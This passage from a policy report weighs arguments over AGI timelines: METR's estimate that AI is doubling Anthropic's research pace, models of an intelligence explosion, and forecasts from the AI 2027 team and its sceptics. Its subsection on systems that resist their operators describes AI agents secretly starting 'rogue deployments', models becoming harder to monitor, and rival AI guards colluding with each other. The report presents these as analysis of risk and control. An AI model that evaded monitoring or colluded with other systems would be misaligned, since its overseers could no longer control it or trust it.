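| Burnham, 2026 | Unclear, but Britain has its own tests | A Cabinet committee, no bill yet | Partly supported |

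The critics are right about much of what officials said. The US-China Commission failed almost every test, and von der Leyen took a date largely from people with a commercial interest in AI and presented it as the Commission's expectation. The critics' claim that the companies' timelines produced government policy is weaker. The most forceful American measures had other origins, and the acts that mention AGI by name cost very little. Europe's gigafactories are the most expensive possible exception, but the plan was motivated by ordinary industrial rivalry as well as belief in AGI, and the rivalry alone might have produced it.

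This judgement is based on what governments have published, and secret defence budgets could include substantial spending on AGI. The comparison is also unfair to the European Commission, which looks worse than most partly because the ICCL made it name its sources. Nobody has forced the same disclosure for Trump's order or Burnham's speech, and the papers behind either might cite the same three chief executives.

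## How do those who expect AGI soon reply?

Officials who took a date from AI companies on trust may still have been right to expect AGI soon. Some of the most detailed arguments for this view come from people outside the companies. They mainly argue that AI can become far more capable without spreading through society, because a single laboratory can use it to build better AI.

### One adopter is enough

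*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company whose AI agents help design their own successors. Progress speeds up sharply once AI can do nearly all the research, and hospitals and tax offices play almost no part in the story. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, defend this focus in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They think the most important adopters are the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. The laboratories face little regulation, are very skilled at using AI, and already test new models on their own work.

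If they are right, slow diffusion hardly delays AI research. A drug company has to wait for patients to recover or relapse, while an AI laboratory mostly has to wait for its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whatever the laboratory builds would still face the obstacles outside it. They also expect AI research to be automated gradually. Alexander and colleagues agree that nothing will happen in a single leap, but they don't find this reassuring, because a continuous slope can still be as steep as Mount Everest's. The two sides therefore disagree about how fast the change will be.

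The scenario's date, 2027, was earlier than its authors' own median forecasts. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for AI as capable as the best people at virtually everything was 2028, while Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's was 2031. By November, they reported in Asterisk, events and a better forecasting model had moved their medians to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the chance reaches one half, so all three still considered 2027 possible. But a minister who planned for 2027 because of the title would have been more alarmed than the authors were. Careful forecasters moved their medians by two to four years in seven months, which is a good reason not to build a policy around any particular year.

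### Two years of progress in one

In 2026 the evidence pointed the other way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR published its conclusions in November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

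METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, the pace is 1.9 times what it was (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

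The 80% applies only to the increase. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8, and without it the company would still progress at 1.2.

The estimate is also fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. With an 80% share, AI would add only about a third to the old pace at 1.4, and less than a tenth at 1.1. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

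Outsiders would have trouble seeing the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to believe.

METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, but readers can't check METR's grounds for crediting AI with most of the gain. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

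METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its estimate is far better evidence than a chief executive's forecast. But the estimate is still one organisation's judgement about one company, based largely on data nobody else can see.

### How much faster are the researchers?

A doubled pace may understate how much AI is speeding up the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, tries to work out how much faster they must have become.

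A model's abilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it and on how well its algorithms use that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Cotra estimates that they must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. If the two matter equally, one simple model of the rate of discovery is

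*D* = *L*^½ × *C*^½.

If *C* stays on its old path, doubling *D* takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough guess for the current speed-up is ten, meaning each researcher does ten days of work per calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

The result depends heavily on the assumed formula. Under the stricter production formula with ρ at −1, where labour and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, even unlimited labour could never quite double the rate of discovery. If METR's finding is right, it is evidence that a shortage of experiments limits AI research less than this formula implies, or that AI also helps researchers choose better experiments. If the shortage does limit research that much, METR's estimate is probably too high.

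A second calculation starts from computer code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, says in a July note that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality matters a lot here, because most of the growth in code that Demirer and colleagues measured didn't carry through to releases.

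### Could the process sustain itself?

Faster research would become recursive self-improvement in the alarming sense, a software-driven intelligence explosion, only if the acceleration continued even when the laboratory got no more chips and hired no more people. The economist Karthik Tadepalli works out what this would require in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly enough. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it grows too slowly, the people doing the remaining tasks slow everything down. Efficiency is the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If only capability improved, the laboratory would spread the same chips over more tasks without gaining AI workers.

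The condition for efficiency is easiest to see from past growth. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, while the efficiency of AI on fixed tasks grew about 2.5-fold. Dividing one growth rate by the other, in logarithms, gives

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Each doubling of research effort therefore produced a 2.1-fold gain in efficiency. If AI supplies the effort, that gain is slightly more than enough to double the effort again, so progress accelerates. With a ratio of 0.9, each doubling would produce only a 1.87-fold gain, and progress would slow down.

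Tadepalli measures capability using METR's data on the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs a person. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power.

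Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. An explosion happens only if both ratios are above 1.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of one, and it would change if the ranges did. A sturdier result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. So a government trying to tell whether an explosion was coming would learn most by measuring efficiency inside the laboratories. Published estimates of efficiency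 currently differ by a factor of about ten.

The model leaves out two likely obstacles, the computing power needed to train new AI systems and that needed to run experiments. Either could stop a loop that continues in the model. The model also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes, but a five-minute decision about which question to study may be harder to automate than twenty hours of routine coding.

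The CRUX results, in which reviewers rejected AI agents' papers, are only a partial guide to work inside an AI laboratory. The laboratory needs its agents to make the next model better, not to satisfy reviewers, and a computer can check much of the improvement by running tests. AI research may therefore be easier to automate than the rest of science, at least until the tests stop measuring what the laboratory cares about.

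METR's findings put Anthropic somewhere near the start of Narayanan's chain from delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI can't yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". Narayanan is right that delegation alone doesn't bring an explosion. But the pace at Anthropic has apparently doubled with people still in charge, so governments may face much faster progress long before any intelligence explosion.

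Mowshowitz says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, and a single year of acceleration is a very short trend. The evidence doesn't support a date, but it does make it much harder to defend Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 statement that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

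This reply is the most damaging one for the normal technology view because it shows that slow diffusion can't rule out very rapid progress in a few buildings. Whether that progress would change the world just as rapidly depends on how quickly people use the results and whether AI could itself overcome the obstacles.

### Adoption without permission

Alexander and colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor looked for adoption in the wrong places. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay the vendor, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can now type the plan into a chatbot. The AI Futures Project cites surveys showing that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In another survey, 51% of government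 employees used AI daily or several times a week.

Those who expect AGI soon attribute the speed of AI adoption to the technology's generality. A lawyer can consult a language model much as they would consult a paralegal, so nobody has to redesign the office first. Factory workers had little use for an electric motor until their employer installed one, but employees can bring AI to work themselves, sometimes against company policy. The most eager users therefore set the pace of adoption, rather than the most cautious institutions.

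Narayanan and Kapoor's point about intensity of use applies to some of these figures, since they would count a doctor who asks a chatbot one question a month as a user. Alexander and colleagues reply that time is a poor measure of importance, because Amazon transformed shopping even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. They add that an official could take a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. In April 2025 several news outlets suggested that the Trump administration had done so, because popular models recommended a similar formula. The government denied this, and the similarity doesn't prove it.

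Both sides are partly right, because advice from AI spreads quickly when it takes only one curious person to use it, while the large productivity gains still require firms to reorganise. But the surveys undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 claim that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, since doctors had apparently begun using chatbots for decisions about patients without waiting for their hospitals. This matters to governments because a regulator that monitors only what hospitals buy would miss such use.

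### Could AI remove the slow steps?

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a slow feedback loop is self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project replies that the loop doesn't have to be slow, since people learn to drive in a few months. The cars needed enormous amounts of driving because their software learned little from each mile. Future AI might learn from as few examples as a teenager does, or fewer.

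The comparison leaves out the teenager's sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. A more serious problem is that a company must also prove that its car is safe, which is a separate task from teaching it to drive. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its car does better, a company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, however little practice the car needed. Better learning would shorten the development of a new car or drug, but it wouldn't shorten this kind of test unless regulators came to trust simulations.

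Alexander and colleagues make a similar argument about social knowledge. ChatGPT has several hundred million conversations a day, and they say an AI that learned efficiently might find out a great deal about people from them without formal experiments. Such an AI probably would learn a lot about how people think, but it would have more trouble finding out whether a tax reform creates jobs, because conversations don't include a comparison group that lived under the old tax.

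The larger claim is that AI could take over the tasks that people still do. In Asterisk, both camps accept that this would follow from "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best people, only faster and more cheaply. Such AI would move to new tasks as easily as a person does when a machine takes over the old ones, so human work would stop being a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can build it in a laboratory. They think a system could become that general only by doing real work for a long time, and that this would limit the pace of progress. *AI 2027* expects laboratories to reach that generality first and the rest of the economy to follow.

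The company in He and colleagues' study automated much of its own code reviewing within months, which supports *AI 2027* where a firm is free to change its procedures. But a firm can't change the law, so a more capable model wouldn't remove a statutory requirement that a doctor sign a prescription. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, but that assumes an extraordinary talent for persuasion, one of the abilities in dispute.

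Alexander and colleagues object that, on persuasion and forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor set the limit of what is possible at the level people happen to have reached. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock found "superforecasters" who did better, and later the site Metaculus found ways to combine many people's forecasts that did better still. This history is a good reason to doubt any fixed limit, but it doesn't show that AI will far exceed the present one. Alexander and colleagues grant that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most skills.

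They also acknowledge that industry would change more slowly if it needed robots and rebuilt factories. So this reply weakens the normal technology view most for office work, and least for work where AI has to deal with materials, patients or laws.

### Systems that resist their operators

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI by restricting its access and watching what it does. The AI Futures Project agrees that this is valuable while AI is close to human ability. In one ending of its scenario, humanity survives partly because a mediocre control system gives people time to develop something better. They disagree about what happens once AI becomes much more capable than the people watching it.

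Ordinary computer security relies on knowing who is on your side. An office can trust its spam filter not to work against it. An intelligence agency also has to worry about loyalty, because no password policy protects it from an officer who secretly works for the enemy. Alexander and colleagues think advanced AI will be more like the officer than the filter. Adding more AI defenders won't help if those defenders are disloyal too. In the scenario's worst ending, the American and Chinese systems meant to guard against each other make a deal instead.

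Existing systems provide some evidence for the worry. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This conclusion is tentative, and starting such a group is much easier than keeping it hidden or doing serious harm with it. But Britain's AI Security Institute has also found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

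Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is why companies should limit what AI may do. They agree in Asterisk that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. But AI agents speed up research most when they have wide access to a laboratory's code and computers. Companies also have less commercial incentive to carefully control an agent that works only inside the company, because no customer sees it fail.

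This reply shows that safety tests have to account for the possibility that a system may try to cheat, and that laboratories need supervision earlier than most of their customers do. It doesn't show that control will fail. Where AI does only what its operators permit, the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are still the sensible ones.

### When "long" means a decade

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in April 2025 that it would be a mistake for governments to wait until the sceptics are worried. *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* points out that people who doubted AGI was close used to mean that it was many decades away, if it was possible at all. By 2025 many of them meant ten or twenty years. Ten years is a short time for a government, which can easily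 spend that long building a power station.

The shift is real, but it wasn't all in one direction, since the *AI 2027* team pushed its own dates back in the same year. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't adopted ten-year timelines either. Alexander and colleagues complained that they could find no date in the original essay and guessed 50 to 100 years, based on the gap between industrialisation and electrification. Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to giving a number in the joint essay, where they expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI.

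The AI Futures Project argues that governments should begin preparing now even if that is correct. People today wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less, and used antibiotics more sparingly. But somebody understood the causes of all those problems at the time, so these examples make early action look easier than it usually is. A committee that met in 1900 to prepare for computers would probably have wasted its money. The argument works best for preparations that take a long time and are useful in any case, such as training inspectors. It only weakly supports a licensing law, which a parliament can draft now and pass later.

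Alexander and colleagues also deny that AI catastrophe is too speculative to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI catastrophe with nuclear war, but forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a COVID pandemic was too uncertain to act on because the forecasts relied on unconfirmed assumptions. These replies are fair but limited, since one forecast that came true can't show how often such alarms are false.

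Toner's other contribution fits better with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, also from April 2025, she describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between a new capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. She argues that governments can't prevent this spread for long, so they should use the buffer to prepare their defences.

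For hacking, the gap between closed and open-weight models in 2026 suggests a buffer of roughly four to seven months. That buffer could shrink if research accelerates. A developer that would need six months to match today's best model at its current pace would need only three if that pace doubled. The buffer starts when a laboratory first has the capability, which may be well before the public hears about it. It therefore makes sense even for a minister who expects AGI in 2060 to start now, provided that the work is on defences against particular misuses.

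### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, members of both camps met for a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who attended, wrote the first draft of the joint essay that appeared in Asterisk that November. Readers can compare the essay's shared forecasts with the events of the following year.

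| What both camps thought in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course, with Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't work by itself for long periods | Doubtful, since one Anthropic model worked on a proof for 30 hours |
| In early 2029, AI still won't independently discover new science | Doubtful, since AI has solved long-open problems in mathematics and physics |
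| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Undecided |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight | Undecided |

A defender of the third forecast could say that people chose the problems and checked the answers, so AI didn't make the discoveries independently. Even so, both camps, including the people known for short timelines, seem to have underestimated what AI could do by itself.

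Both camps also agreed that AI research would speed up before strong AGI, but "not dramatically so", because some other part of the process would always become the bottleneck. METR's estimate casts doubt on that forecast. Anthropic's safety policy uses the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" for a pace twice the fastest the company sustained before AI contributed much. The company has told prospective investors that it may soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If so, the forecast was wrong, unless a doubling doesn't count as dramatic.

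The policies both camps support have held up better. Both want research on alignment, along with methods of control that would work even if alignment failed. They agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and developers to explain in detail why they think a system is safe. They also support legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, more technical expertise in government, and the spread of useful AI through the economy without forcing it into everything.

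Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as one safeguard among several. *AI 2027* treats alignment as essential because it expects the other safeguards to fail against AI that is far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

Some of the remaining quarter may come from a misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that nonproliferation would ban open-weight models and leave a few companies in control. Alexander and colleagues say they don't want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone, and doubt that more than a few safety groups do. They expect the companies' systems to become dangerous long before open ones, so they would focus on rules for the largest developers and treaties between states. Such rules wouldn't obviously increase the companies' power, but a treaty restricting chips might if it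 left today's leading companies with most of them.

The two sides do disagree about whether spreading AI widely makes a country more resilient. The AI Futures Project asks whether a government that suddenly needed tighter sanctions on terrorists would prefer a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. The banks would be easier to direct, but they would also be easier for one attacker to disable, which is the danger Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. A country needs some ability to direct its institutions and some protection against such attacks, and neither side's examples show how much of one to give up for the other.

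Each side has said less about what would change its mind. Besides their concession about recursive self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. The *AI 2027* team treats some tests of AI's research skills as important evidence of how close automation is, and expects AI to stop failing at simple tasks within about ten years. If AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in the late 2030s, that would count heavily against their view. Neither side named a result that could settle the dispute in the next two or three years, but they said they were working together on measurements that might.

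Finally, they agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard that is for an outsider. METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested, so that legislators can read the full assessment. A confidential briefing might be enough, because it would let officials see the redacted evidence without showing it to Anthropic's competitors.
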